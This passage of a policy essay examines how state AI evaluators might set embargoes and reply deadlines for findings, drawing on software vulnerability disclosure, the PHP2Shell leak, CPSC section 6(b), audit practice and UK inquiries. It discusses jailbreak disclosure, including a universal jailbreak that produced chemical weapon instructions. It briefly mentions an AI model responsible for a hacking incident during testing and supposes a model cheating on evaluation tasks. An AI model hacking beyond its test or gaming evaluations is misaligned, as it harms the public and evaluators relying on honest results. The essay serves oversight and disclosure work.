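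Company lawyers are likely to object that a reply could be used as an admission in court, and they might reduce every answer to a statement that the company takes safety seriously. Short, factual questions would make that harder. The evaluator could ask whether the company accepts the result, what it has changed and when, and whether users of the current model are still exposed. The company could answer all of these without revealing the details of a fix. If a truthful answer would alert attackers to an open flaw, the evaluator could withhold that answer until the flaw is fixed.

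A bigger difficulty is that voluntary evaluators can't force developers to accept the rule. A developer might give up its preview of the draft to avoid the duty to reply, and the evaluator would then lose its help in finding errors. It would be better to write the duty into the access agreement and apply it whether or not the developer asks for a preview. The duty should cover only serious findings, since a company that had to answer every minor result would soon assign the job to junior staff with a template. Evaluators could invite developers without an agreement, like Moonshot, to reply on the same terms.

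AISI's response to its own failure is a reasonable model for companies. It said publicly what had gone wrong and what it would change, and it searched about 40,000 old test transcripts for similar behaviour. It has since committed to running such tests without internet access until it has stronger controls, according to Bot Mutiny. Each of these steps is specific enough for an outsider to ask later whether AISI has taken it.

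## Embargoes in security research

A developer that asks an evaluator to hold back a finding can cite a precedent from computer security, where researchers often tell a software maker about a flaw before they tell the public. They call this *coordinated disclosure*. The maker gets an embargo, but under the best-known policies the maker cannot extend it indefinitely or stop publication.

### From private report to publication

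CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, has coordinated reports of software flaws since 1988. A typical disclosure has four steps:

1. The finder sends the maker a private report with enough detail to reproduce the flaw.
2. The maker acknowledges the report and checks whether the flaw is real and how serious it is.
3. The maker writes and tests a fix, sometimes with the finder's help.
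4. The maker releases the fix, and one or both sides publish an account of the flaw.

CERT/CC also typically shares its draft with the maker and the finder one to two weeks before publication, according to *An Overview of the Coordination Process*. The maker can comment on the draft, but CERT/CC makes the final decision on what to publish. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* says it will post a maker's statement even if the maker disputes CERT/CC's assessment.

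The other influential policy comes from Google Project Zero (2019), a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, including Google's own. The two policies set these deadlines:

| | CERT/CC | Project Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Usual deadline for publication | 45 days after the report | 90 days after the report |
| Extension | Negotiable, for example if an industry standard has to change | 14 days, if the maker commits to a fix in that time |
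| If attackers are already using the flaw | Usually sooner | 7 days |

If the maker releases a fix within the 90 days, Project Zero waits another 30 days before publishing the details, so that users have time to install it. If the fix came out on day 90, Project Zero would publish on day 120.

In July 2025, Project Zero announced a trial in which it would also tell the public about each report within about a week of filing it (Willis, 2025). The notice gives the maker, the product, the date of the report and the deadline, but no technical details. It is mainly meant to alert companies that build the maker's code into their own products, since they will need to pass the fix on to their users. The trial was still running in November 2026.

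### Why it matters who sets the date

For more than a decade before Google adopted deadlines, its researchers let makers choose the publication date. Many fixes took over six months, and some flaws were never fixed. A maker that controls the date can put off a difficult repair without the public finding out, and the finder can do little except break the agreement. With a deadline, the maker knows that its customers will hear about the flaw whether or not a fix is ready.

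Project Zero also rarely makes exceptions. Google had extended the deadline in only 10 of 2,103 cases, including a 216-day embargo for Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in computer processors. If a maker says it will not fix a reported flaw, Project Zero publishes the details, so a maker can't dismiss a flaw as trivial and still have it kept secret as too dangerous to discuss.

The main objection is that publishing an unfixed flaw helps attackers. Project Zero replies that its reports usually describe only one part of an attack, and that anyone skilled enough to build the rest could probably have managed without the report. CERT/CC argues that if nobody discloses flaws responsibly, frustrated researchers will publish them anyway to put pressure on the maker.

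### Whether deadlines speed up fixes

Project Zero's records suggest that makers work to its deadlines. Between February 2015, when it introduced the 14-day extension, and July 2025, makers fixed 1,629 of 1,927 flaws within 90 days. They fixed another 238, about four-fifths of the remainder, during the extension, leaving 60 that Project Zero disclosed without a fix.

More recent figures come from Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency*, a public list of its reports. On 3 November 2026, the 2026 list gave fix times for 57 flaws. The median was 42 days, and only three took more than 90. These figures somewhat understate fix times because more than 40 other reports were still open and within their deadlines, and some of those will take longer. Six more were overdue, five of them in Google's own products. The oldest of these dated from March, so a deadline does not guarantee a fix even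 when the same company finds the flaw and makes the product.

Project Zero also says that one maker's response time improved by 40 percent over seven years, and that another doubled the frequency of its security updates. But there was no comparison group, and makers might have become faster anyway. Some makers also seem to have prioritized Project Zero's reports over those without deadlines, so part of the gain may have come from delaying other fixes. Deadlines probably speed up the fixes they apply to, but their effect on overall security is less certain.

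### The PHP leak of October 2026

About 70 percent of websites use the programming language PHP. In 2024 one of the language's developers noticed signs of a serious flaw in how it manages memory. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) explains that the security team could not agree on a fix and that nobody had yet shown how to exploit the flaw. Work stalled and restarted for months, which the foundation calls "a structural failure". The team appears to have had no outside deadline.

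On 11 August 2026, the security firm Calif and OpenAI separately reported that attackers could use the flaw to run their own code on a server. Wiz, another security firm, sent a related report on 24 August. The foundation made the flaw its top priority and planned to publish fixes for it and a second flaw on 22 October, 72 days after the first reports. That was longer than CERT/CC's usual deadline and shorter than Project Zero's.

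By October the secret had been shared widely, including with several security companies and the distributors who package PHP for their customers. The embargo broke on 20 October. In *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team*, Daubois (2026) describes an anonymous forum post that spread through screenshots, followed by public confirmation from the security company watchTowr. According to Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean*, the forum user had not known about the restrictions. Greig (2026) reports in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* that Calif also published a demonstration video by mistake.

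Early the next morning Chainguard, one of the distributors, released the fix to its own customers. The PHP Foundation complained that attackers could now study the fix while everyone else was still waiting for it. Chainguard's chief executive said reports of attacks had justified the early release, but *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (Barnes, 2026) argues that those reports don't withstand scrutiny.

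PHP brought its release forward by a day, to 21 October. Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline, and Constantin (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell 'more complicated than expected to exploit', BSI says* that Japanese banks went offline too. Other operators spent the day working out whether they used PHP, where to get the update and how to tell whether it had installed, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). The rumours made this harder. Daubois found that the most repeated advice applied only to the second flaw, and that none of the write-ups he read mentioned the official notice's first recommendation for the main flaw.

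The confirmed harm was small compared with the number of websites at risk. By 22 October the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempted attacks, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials said that none had worked. Some attacks did succeed later that month:

- Attackers obtained password data and login secrets from a European government body, according to The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning Activity* (2026).
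- Attackers compromised 24 firewalls and breached a network linked to the US government, according to Corvin (2026), in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*.

In *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over*, Whittaker (2026) judged that by 30 October the world had largely avoided a wave of mass website hacks.

It is hard to say how much of this harm came from the leak. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempts to 17 October, three days before the embargo broke. Mass activity began only after PHP had released the fix, which attackers could have studied whenever it came out. The leak shortened the 72-day embargo by one day, when the fix was almost ready.

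Greig cites an estimate from Cisco's security researchers that about half of vulnerable PHP systems may never receive the fix, partly because PHP no longer updates its older versions. Arghire (2026) reports in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* that PHP had to release another round of patches in November because the October fix was incomplete.

A state evaluator that agrees to an embargo should therefore plan for a leak. It could limit how many people know the details and keep an accurate public statement ready from the first day. The agreement with the developer should also end the embargo if the finding gets out, so that the evaluator doesn't have to stay silent while rumours spread.

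### How AI findings differ from software flaws

A jailbreak is the AI finding most like a software flaw, because the developer can sometimes block it. Companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, according to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026). If the model runs on the company's own servers, every user gets the fix at once, so Project Zero's extra 30 days are unnecessary. Even the 90-day deadline may be too long.

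However, blocking one jailbreak may leave many others. Research by one of the two found that two of four leading models had tens to hundreds of *universal* jailbreaks, which work across a wide range of harmful requests. Google says that fixing such problems requires "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", though Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute this. As with PHP, the first fix may be incomplete, so the evaluator has another reason to retest.

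Project Zero's defence of publishing unfixed flaws is also weaker for jailbreaks. Turning one of its reports into a working attack takes skill and time, but almost anyone can copy a prompt. An evaluator may therefore have good reason to withhold the prompt, though not the result, for longer than 90 days.

A dangerous capability has no patch in the ordinary sense. If Tern can carry out cyber-attacks, Northlight can restrict who uses it or block certain requests, but the model will still have the skill. An embargo makes sense only if somebody can use the time. If Tern turned out to be good at finding flaws in hospital software, the evaluator might reasonably wait while the software's makers repaired them. But the length of the embargo should then depend on how long the repairs take, and Northlight would have little claim to control it. The wait would harm the public least if Northlight had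 not yet released Tern.

An embargo does little to help a developer fix a model whose weights people have already downloaded. But announcing a dangerous capability might show attackers which model to download, so a short delay could still be worthwhile if defenders used it to prepare.

### A 90-day embargo on a short-lived model

Software such as PHP stays in use for decades, while AI companies replace their leading models within months. In early August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave described GPT-5.6 Sol as OpenAI's flagship model. By 23 October, AISI had published test results for the newer GPT-6 Astra.

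AISI published its report on the July hacking incident within a week. A 90-day embargo would have lasted until 26 October. By then, Anthropic had released Claude Mythos 5.1, the successor to the model responsible for most of the incident.

In an invented example, Northlight launches Tern on 1 June and replaces it on 1 October, 122 days later. On launch day, the evaluator tells Northlight about a serious weakness in Tern's safeguards. The table shows how much of Tern's time on the market would pass before the public heard about the weakness.

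| Rule | Public learns on | Share of Tern's commercial life already over |
|---|---|---|
| Notice within a week, without details | 8 June | 6% |
| CERT/CC's 45 days | 16 July | 37% |
| Fix on day 30, details 30 days later | 31 July | 49% |
| 90 days without a fix | 30 August | 74% |
| Fix on day 90, details 30 days later | 29 September | 98% |

In the last case, Northlight meets the deadline, but the public gets the details only two days before Tern is replaced. If the evaluator had found the weakness a month after launch, even the plain 90-day deadline would have expired on 29 September. Publication would still be useful then, since some customers keep using old models and the successor may have the same weakness, but it would come too late for most people deciding whether to buy Tern.

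An early notice would solve part of this problem. Customers would not learn how serious the weakness was, but they could ask Northlight about it, and journalists would know when to expect the full report. The notice would also make it much harder to drop the finding quietly. Northlight might object that a vague notice would alarm people about what could be a minor fault. Willis argues that the mere existence of a software flaw should no longer surprise or alarm anyone, but flaws in AI models may still alarm customers. The evaluator could reduce this risk by giving Northlight the first week to check the facts and by issuing notices only for serious findings.

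### Proposals for reporting AI flaws

Several groups have tried to adapt coordinated disclosure to AI. One proposal is the 2025 paper *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, whose co-authors included staff of HackerOne, a company that runs flaw-reporting programmes. The paper calls for standard flaw reports and a central hub to collect them, according to Cohen and Sherrets's summary in *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure*. It also calls for legal protection, known as a *safe harbour*, for researchers who test models in good faith. Many companies' terms of service forbid activities that such testing may require.

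Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that these problems persisted in August 2026. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from whatever flaw-reporting programmes they have. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI's safety address about a universal jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. If a maker ignored Project Zero in this way, Project Zero would still publish the flaw after 90 days. A researcher with a dangerous jailbreak can't safely threaten to publish it, because the prompt could help someone build the weapon.

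OpenAI and Anthropic pay outsiders for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but require them to sign non-disclosure agreements. Anthropic's agreement forbids participants to reveal jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", outside the programme without the company's express consent. OpenAI's covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications. Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that such agreements replace a temporary embargo with permanent silence. The agreements may also prevent a researcher from warning a second company whose model has the same weakness.

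The companies have a reasonable case for some lasting secrecy. A jailbreak that one developer has blocked might still work on another company's model, or a small change might get it past the new filter. This is a reason to protect the prompt and the harmful answers, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave would let an NDA cover both. But they want researchers to be free to describe their findings in general terms after a fix or a reasonable period, and to tell governments and other affected companies.

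Anthropic already runs one programme on more open terms, a reporting channel for cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5. It set up the channel after an alleged jailbreak led the US government to shut down access to the model. Anyone can submit a report without an NDA, tell other affected companies, and publish after coordinating the timing with Anthropic. But if Anthropic could postpone publication indefinitely, the arrangement would have the same weakness as the old practice of letting software makers choose the date.

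Barton-Cooper and Gleave would eventually like an independent clearinghouse to handle these reports. It would grade each jailbreak, tell all affected labs and relevant government bodies at the same time, and help the finder publish after a limited embargo. In July 2026, university researchers released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws into CERT/CC's existing process. The tool is at an early stage and depends on the labs choosing to take part.

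Telling every affected lab at once would protect more users but also create more chances for a leak. Project Zero does not share its reports with third parties by default, because it has seen such sharing lead to leaks and slower fixes. A clearinghouse could reduce the risk of a leak by testing a jailbreak itself and sending the prompt only to companies whose models are vulnerable to it.

A state evaluator doesn't need to wait for a clearinghouse. It can write a deadline into its access agreement before testing begins, and set different rules for the result and the method. For Tern, the clause might read:

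> The evaluator will publish its results on launch day or 30 days after giving them to Northlight, whichever is later. Until a retest shows that Northlight's fix works, the evaluator may withhold details that would help an attacker.

If the evaluator reported the weakness on launch day, customers would learn about it on 1 July, when Tern had three-quarters of its commercial life left. Northlight would have a month to work on a fix without public pressure. If Northlight never found a fix, the evaluator could keep withholding the prompt, but customers would still know that the safeguards had failed.

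## Advance notice by auditors, inspectors and safety regulators

Auditors, inspectors and accident investigators show people their findings before publication, mainly to catch mistakes and to be fair to those they criticise, whereas security researchers hold back a finding so that the maker has time to fix a flaw. Some official bodies finish this review in a day, while others have taken many months. Their rules are a useful guide for AISI and CAISI, which also publish official criticism that can damage an organisation's reputation.

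The table compares four systems. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress, and the Care Quality Commission (CQC) inspects hospitals, care homes and other care services in England. Air accident investigators follow Annex 13 of the Chicago Convention, a set of rules that the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) maintains. Credit rating agencies are private firms that judge how likely a company or government is to repay its debts, but EU law sets the notice they must give.

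| | Who sees what | Time to respond | Who decides on changes | Is the reply published? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAO | The audited agency sees the draft report | 7 to 30 calendar days | GAO | Yes, in the report |
| CQC | The care provider sees the draft report | 10 working days | CQC's assessor | Not as part of the check |
| ICAO Annex 13 | Governments involved, including that of the country where the aircraft was made, see the draft final report | 60 days | The investigating country | Yes, if the report does not adopt the comments and the government wants them attached |
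| EU credit rating agencies | The rated company or government sees the rating and the main reasons for it | At least 24 hours | The rating agency | No |

### Auditors and care inspectors

GAO sets the comment period to suit each audit and the needs of Congress. When necessary, it also asks the agency to review separately whether the draft contains classified or sensitive information. Keeping this review separate from the comments helps because officials checking for such information then have less occasion to argue about the draft's tone.

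Under GAO's government auditing standards, auditors should change the report if an agency's objection is valid and supported by evidence. If they disagree, they explain why in the report. They can publish without comments if the agency takes too long. GAO includes the agency's comment letters, so readers can see the objection and the auditors' answer together. In the Tern example, Northlight replied that the evaluator's tasks were easier than real attacks, and readers had no way to judge this claim. An evaluator following GAO's practice would add a few sentences on how it chose the tasks.

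Under GAO's 2004 protocols, members of Congress who had requested an audit could also get a copy of the draft when the agency received it. The members could then compare the draft with the final report and ask about anything missing. AISI could make the same offer to a parliamentary committee, in confidence. Northlight would then have to consider whether it could defend to a legislator each change it requested.

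CQC runs a narrower check. A provider has 10 working days from the date of CQC's email to comment on the draft's accuracy, and the assessor decides whether to amend it. According to CQC's *Assessing quality and performance*, new information from the provider does not normally affect the final judgement or rating. In the guidance's example, a senior member of staff tells an assessor that a safety policy does not exist, and the provider later sends one in. Without this rule, a provider could write the missing policy after the inspection and ask for a better rating.

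A state evaluator needs a similar rule for repairs. If Northlight blocks the jailbreak after seeing the draft, the evaluator can report the repair but should keep the original finding.

An accuracy check can extend beyond correcting errors. CQC's older guidance also invited providers to point out incomplete evidence. This is reasonable because a report can mislead by omission, but almost anyone who dislikes a report can argue that it left something out. An evaluator could ask the developer to identify the missing evidence and say which sentence it would change.

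CQC leaves most remaining disputes until after publication. A provider then has 15 working days to request a review of its rating, in no more than 500 words, according to the law firm Stephensons. The provider can only argue that the inspector did not follow the correct process for deciding and combining ratings. This keeps disputes from delaying the report, but it is hard on a provider whose inspector followed the process and still reached the wrong conclusion. An AI evaluator could agree to review new evidence after publication and publish any correction as prominently as the original finding.

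### Air accident reports

After an air accident, the country where it happened usually leads the investigation. According to ICAO's training material, the lead country must send the draft final report to other governments, including those of the countries where the aircraft was registered, operated, designed and manufactured. These governments have 60 days from the date of the covering letter to send "significant and substantiated" comments. Airlines and manufacturers usually comment through their governments.

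The investigating country must include the substance of the comments in the report, or attach them if the government that sent them prefers. Neither option requires everyone to agree on the cause of the accident. A similar rule could suit joint evaluations, such as those by AISI and CAISI, in which one institute might want to record a disagreement without delaying the other.

A dispute over the 2019 crash of a Boeing 737 MAX in Ethiopia shows how the arrangement can fail. When Ethiopia published its final report in December 2022, the US National Transportation Safety Board complained that the report linked to an outdated version of its comments. The board preserved its right of reply by publishing the comments itself. It agreed that Boeing's flight-control software had contributed to the crash, but thought the report paid too little attention to the crew's performance.

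The sixty days need not delay action on an urgent danger, because Annex 13 requires accident investigators to recommend prompt preventive action at any stage of the investigation, without waiting for the final report. An AI evaluator could similarly issue a short warning and leave disputes over the explanation for a later report.

A deadline for comments also doesn't ensure that the final report is published. IFALPA, the international pilots' federation, and six other aviation bodies have complained that countries publish some investigations late and never finish others. An access agreement therefore needs a publication deadline too.

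### One working day for a credit rating

Credit rating agencies give the shortest notice of the four. *Rules on the presentation of credit ratings and rating outlooks*, a British copy of the EU rules, requires an agency to notify the rated company or government of a rating at least a full working day before publishing it. The notice must include the main grounds for the rating so that the recipient can point out factual errors.

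*Disclosure and Presentation of Credit Ratings* (2023), from the EU markets regulator ESMA, interprets the notice period as at least 24 hours. If the rating agency sends its notice outside the recipient's working hours, the period starts when the recipient's office next opens. The agency can publish sooner if the recipient confirms that it has found no errors, and it can publish once the period ends even if the recipient has not replied.

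Short notice makes sense when a finding can move markets, because each extra hour gives people more time to leak it or trade on it. If Northlight's shares are publicly traded, anyone who sees the draft on Tern should be subject to the usual trading restrictions.

The rating agency Standard & Poor's showed the US Treasury a draft announcement a few hours before it downgraded US government debt for the first time in 2011. Treasury officials found that the draft's projections overstated future deficits by about $2 trillion. The agency corrected the figure but went ahead with the downgrade. The Treasury complained that an error so large should have made the agency reconsider, while the agency said the correction did not affect its decision. The review caught a serious mistake but left the agency little time to consider what the mistake implied, so several days would be safer than one for reviewing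 a long AI report.

### Section 6(b) and American product safety

The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) oversees thousands of types of household product. When it wants to warn the public about one of them, section 6(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act gives the maker unusually strong rights. Congress passed the law in 1972 and strengthened companies' rights in 1981. The U.S. Code's *Public disclosure of information* sets out the procedure for information that would let the public identify a maker:

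1. The CPSC sends the maker a summary at least 15 days before publication and invites comments.
2. It takes reasonable steps to make sure that the information is accurate, that disclosure is "fair in the circumstances", and that it serves the purposes of the Act.
3. If the maker says a document is inaccurate and the CPSC still wants to release it, the CPSC gives at least five more days' notice.
4. The maker can then ask a federal court to block the release.
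5. If the CPSC publishes, it includes the maker's comments on request.

A disputed disclosure can therefore take about 20 days without a lawsuit. If the maker sues and the CPSC asks for a fast decision, the court has 30 days to rule, which could bring the total to about 50 days. The court can block the release if the CPSC did not take the reasonable steps required in the second stage. If the CPSC publishes inaccurate or misleading criticism, it must take reasonable steps to publish a retraction in a manner equivalent to the original disclosure.

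Companies have even more control, close to a right of consent, over publication of the reports they must by law send the CPSC about possible serious defects. These reports contain some of the most useful evidence a safety regulator receives, but the CPSC can't publish that information unless one of several conditions applies, such as the company's consent, a formal complaint against the product or a settlement that deals with the hazard.

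The CPSC can shorten the notice, or release a company's own report, if it publishes a finding that public health and safety requires doing so. Much of the procedure also does not apply if the CPSC sues over an imminently hazardous product or has reasonable cause to believe that a product breaks a safety rule.

Ordinary complaints in a public database are exempt too. CPSC's *Information Disclosure Under Section 6(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act* (2023) explains that the agency could say it had received 15 reports about a particular company's lamp without giving the company notice. It would have to give notice and wait before also telling people to stop using the lamp, although the number is of little use without that advice.

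The procedure also covers documents that journalists and others request under the Freedom of Information Act, following a Supreme Court decision in 1980. If a requested document names 20 companies, the CPSC sends each one a copy with the other 19 names removed, then waits for all of them to respond, according to *Delay and Secrecy*, a report for the consumer group Public Citizen (Gregg, 2019). The CPSC sent 6,639 notices in 2014.

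### The Rock 'n Play

Fisher-Price's Rock 'n Play was an inclined sleeper that held a baby at a 30-degree angle. The company introduced it in October 2009 and promoted it for overnight sleep, although paediatricians advised parents to put babies to sleep flat on their backs. It sold 4.7 million. *Infant Deaths in Inclined Sleepers* (2021), a House Committee on Oversight and Reform staff report that argues for repealing section 6(b), describes what the CPSC knew about the sleeper and when it told the public.

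In February 2018, CPSC staff counted 15 deaths associated with the Rock 'n Play and soon learned of two more. On 31 May the agency warned that babies had died in "inclined sleep products" and urged parents to use the restraints. It did not name the Rock 'n Play or Fisher-Price, an omission the committee attributes to section 6(b). Gregg doubts that many tired parents would have realised that this industry term described something they owned. AISI's colour-coded results had the same weakness, because they did not name the models tested.

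Fisher-Price and the CPSC also disagreed about the evidence. The company told the agency in April 2018 that babies were less likely to die in a Rock 'n Play than in a crib. CPSC officials thought the company had greatly underestimated how many cribs were in use, because families hand them down or sell them second-hand. The agency did not think it had enough data to decide whether the product was a substantial hazard, so it commissioned a study of how babies move in inclined sleepers.

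The secrecy ended because, in early 2019, the CPSC mistakenly sent the magazine *Consumer Reports* injury data that still named products and makers. The CPSC asked the magazine to destroy the data, but the magazine refused and linked at least 29 deaths to the Rock 'n Play. On 1 April, the magazine asked the CPSC to comment on its story. The same day, the CPSC sent Fisher-Price a draft warning and gave it 24 hours to respond instead of the usual 15 days.

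The draft told parents to stop using the product once a baby was three months old or could roll over, whichever came first. On 4 April Fisher-Price proposed removing the age limit, so that parents would stop only when the baby showed signs of rolling over. The CPSC kept the age limit and named the product in a warning on 5 April, citing 10 deaths since 2015. Fisher-Price recalled the product on 12 April, by which time the CPSC had reports of more than 30 deaths.

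CPSC's *Fisher-Price Reannounces Recall of 4.7 Million Rock 'n Play Sleepers* (2023) says at least eight babies died after the original recall. In total, CPSC had received reports of about 100 deaths. Fisher-Price notes that in some cases it has not been able to confirm what happened or whether the product was a Rock 'n Play.

Almost 14 months passed between the staff's count of 17 deaths and the warning that named the product. Section 6(b)'s basic notice periods account for only about three weeks of that. The CPSC could also have used an emergency exception in 2018, although it may have considered its evidence too weak. Even in April 2019 it had only preliminary results from the study, along with reports of more deaths and the prospect of a magazine story.

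But the law made a vague warning much easier to issue than a useful one. Naming the Rock 'n Play could have meant a long dispute with Fisher-Price about accuracy and fairness. The committee believes that without the accidental release, the product might still have been on sale in 2021. This is speculative, since the study's final report might have led to a recall anyway, though months later. That report, in September 2019, found that none of the inclined sleepers tested were safe for infant sleep.

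### The Peloton Tread+

The CPSC acted faster in the case of Peloton's Tread+ treadmill. In March 2021 Peloton learned that a child had died in an accident with the machine, and it says it told the CPSC within a day. On 17 April the CPSC used the emergency exception to urge people with children at home to stop using the treadmill. It knew of 39 incidents, including the death, and said the machine could pull children, pets and objects under its rear roller.

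The CPSC printed a summary of Peloton's reply at the end of the warning, as section 6(b) requires. Peloton called the warning "inaccurate and misleading" and said the treadmill was safe for people who followed the instructions. In a longer statement published the same day, Peloton (2021) denied trying to delay the warning and said it had offered to make a joint announcement.

A parent who read both the CPSC's warning and Peloton's confident denial had to choose between them. The CPSC helped by saying in its warning that it believed at least one incident had happened while a parent was running on the treadmill. Peloton's advice to remove the safety key when the machine was not in use could not have prevented that incident. An evaluator that expects a particular defence can likewise include the evidence readers need to judge it.

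Peloton recalled about 125,000 treadmills on 5 May, 18 days after the warning. According to CPSC's *Peloton Recalls Tread+ Treadmills After One Child Died* (2021), the company had received 72 reports of people, pets or objects being pulled under the machine, besides the child's death. These included 29 injuries to children, including broken bones and severe abrasions. Peloton's chief executive, John Foley, apologised and said the company had been wrong in its first response to the CPSC's recall request (CPSC, 2021).

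Robert Adler, the CPSC's acting chairman, blamed section 6(b) for making cases like Peloton's harder. He said the agency often had to negotiate with a company for weeks before issuing any safety warning (*Statement of Acting Chairman Robert Adler*, 2021). The emergency exception evidently shortened the process for Peloton, but the agency still had to deal with the company's objections.

Peloton had also caused a delay unrelated to section 6(b) by informing the regulator late, which a fast publication rule would not have prevented. According to WFAE's *Peloton agrees to pay a $19 million fine* (2023), the CPSC said the company had received more than 150 incident reports by the time it informed regulators. That is more than twice the number in the recall notice. CPSC's *Peloton Agrees to Pay $19 Million Civil Penalty* (2023) says the settlement covered charges that Peloton had failed to report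 the defect immediately and had distributed recalled treadmills.

### The case for section 6(b)

Defenders of section 6(b) say critics exaggerate how much control companies have. The law firm Mintz (2020) notes that the CPSC makes the decision itself after judging how specific, complete and credible a company's comments are. Companies very rarely sue, and the CPSC can shorten the notice if safety requires it. The law does not give companies a veto over information the CPSC gathers itself.

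Gregg nevertheless calls the process a "virtual veto" because objections and lawsuits take time and money that a small agency may not have. The right to sue can therefore influence a warning even if no company uses it. Crowell & Moring's *New Bills Seek to Repeal Controversial Provision of Product Safety Act* counts the right to go to court before disclosure among the law's most important protections for companies.

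Gregg describes four court cases from 1982 to 1998 in which companies failed to block or reverse a disclosure. In the 1982 case, the CPSC wanted to warn parents that four of a company's toys could choke babies, after four infants had choked on similar toys. The company argued that it should have had a hearing first. The court refused to stop the warning and found the information fair and accurate. In another case, a court found that a press release about dolls had violated the procedure, but it did not order a retraction because the release was not inaccurate or misleading.

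Gregg concludes that companies use the law mainly to cause delay. A defender could answer that the CPSC won these cases because section 6(b) had made it check its facts. According to the agency's workload figures, it overruled companies' claims of inaccuracy 203 times in 2014, equal to about 3 percent of the notices it sent, but the figures don't show how often a company found a real mistake.

Trade associations also objected to a 2014 proposal to loosen the agency's regulation on section 6(b), saying the changes would lead it to publish inaccurate or misleading information and might make companies less willing to cooperate. The first concern is serious, especially for a small company with one product, because many people who hear a false warning will never see the retraction.

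The argument about cooperation is stronger for AISI, which depends on voluntary cooperation, than for the CPSC, since companies must report dangerous defects to the CPSC or risk a fine. Developers could reasonably ask AISI to keep the secrets they hand over confidential, but the CPSC's experience is a warning against extending that protection to evidence of danger.

Members of Congress proposed repealing section 6(b) in 2021 and again in 2023, when *Schakowsky, Blumenthal Introduce Legislation to Strengthen CPSC's Power to Warn Consumers* (Office of Rep. Jan Schakowsky, 2023) announced a new bill. CPSC withdrew its proposed regulatory changes in August 2025. Its *Statement on the Withdrawal of Costly Unsupported and Anti-Competitive Rulemakings* (CPSC, 2025) lists them among several withdrawn proposals. In it, CPSC says that rules that do not reasonably advance safety are no longer priorities.

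### Warning letters in British inquiries

Before publishing, British public inquiries often write to the people they plan to criticise, describing the criticism and inviting a response. Lawyers call this *Maxwellisation*, after a case that the publisher Robert Maxwell lost.

In 1970 the Court of Appeal held that government inspectors investigating Maxwell's company, Pergamon Press, had to give people a fair opportunity to answer allegations before criticising them, but that an outline of the allegations would usually be enough. In 1971 the inspectors reported that Maxwell could not be relied on to run a publicly quoted company properly. He sued, partly because they had not shown him their provisional conclusions. The Court of Appeal rejected his case in 1974, deciding that the inspectors had treated him fairly and did not need to put their conclusions to him after hearing the evidence.

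Inquiries still had reason to be cautious, because a person they criticised might sue and delay the report. The Inquiry Rules 2006 then made warning letters compulsory for inquiries under the Inquiries Act 2005. The chair cannot include significant criticism of a person in the report without first sending them a letter and giving them a reasonable opportunity to respond. A "reasonable" opportunity is more open to dispute than a fixed period such as CQC's 10 working days.

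The best-known delay was in the Iraq Inquiry, which examined Britain's part in the 2003 invasion and its aftermath. The inquiry began in 2009 under Sir John Chilcot and finished public hearings in February 2011, but it did not publish its report until July 2016. It chose to send warning letters, although the 2006 rules did not apply to it. In January 2015 Chilcot said that people were still responding to provisional criticisms and that the report would not appear before that May's general election. In August he was still waiting for the last responses, and families of soldiers killed in Iraq were threatening legal action to make him set a deadline.

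Maxwellisation was only one cause of the delay. The inquiry also spent a long time negotiating with the government over which documents it could publish, including notes from Tony Blair to President George W. Bush. Its final report ran to 2.6 million words. The warning letters probably account for about one of the five and a half years between the last hearings and publication.

Chilcot said the responses had made the report more accurate and complete. They had led the inquiry to government documents it had not received, some of which raised new issues. A one-week check would probably have missed some of that evidence. But if the inquiry had put the substance of its criticisms to witnesses while it was still gathering evidence, they could have helped it find the documents much earlier.

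A November 2016 review made a similar point, concluding that fairness does not always require a separate round of warning letters. Someone who has already had a fair chance to answer the substance of a criticism may not need another when the draft is ready. The House of Commons Treasury Committee commissioned the review from barristers led by Andrew Green, after concern that Maxwellisation had delayed a report on the collapse of the bank HBOS. In 2014, a House of Lords committee had recommended that inquiry chairs should decide whether a warning letter was necessary.

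An AI evaluator can apply this by raising a serious problem with the developer during testing. If the evaluator suspects that Tern is cheating, it can send Northlight the relevant transcripts and ask for an explanation that week. Northlight then has less reason to ask for a long review of the draft, unless the draft contains a new accusation. The developer may deserve a fuller chance to respond if the finding can lead to a fine or a ban.

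### What keeps a review short

A deadline works best if the publisher can publish when it expires. Section 6(b) sets precise time limits, but its 15 days are a minimum wait, and an objection can lead to another round of notice or a court case. A rating agency can publish after 24 hours even if the issuer has not responded. A state evaluator's agreement should therefore set a maximum length for the whole review, including any replies to the developer's comments.

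Tern was on sale for 122 days. If the evaluator gave notice on launch day, CQC's 10 working days would take up about 11 percent of that time, the 50-day dispute under section 6(b) about 41 percent, and ICAO's 60 days nearly half. A review that finished before launch would take up none of it.

It also helps if only factual objections can delay a report. Anyone with the transcripts can check whether Tern completed 31 tasks or 27. It is much harder to settle whether publishing the result is "fair in the circumstances", and a company with good lawyers can debate that for weeks. GAO lets agencies dispute its judgements as well as its facts, but this need not cause much delay because GAO can print the disagreement. An evaluator could therefore invite comments on anything and delay publication only for a specific factual error.

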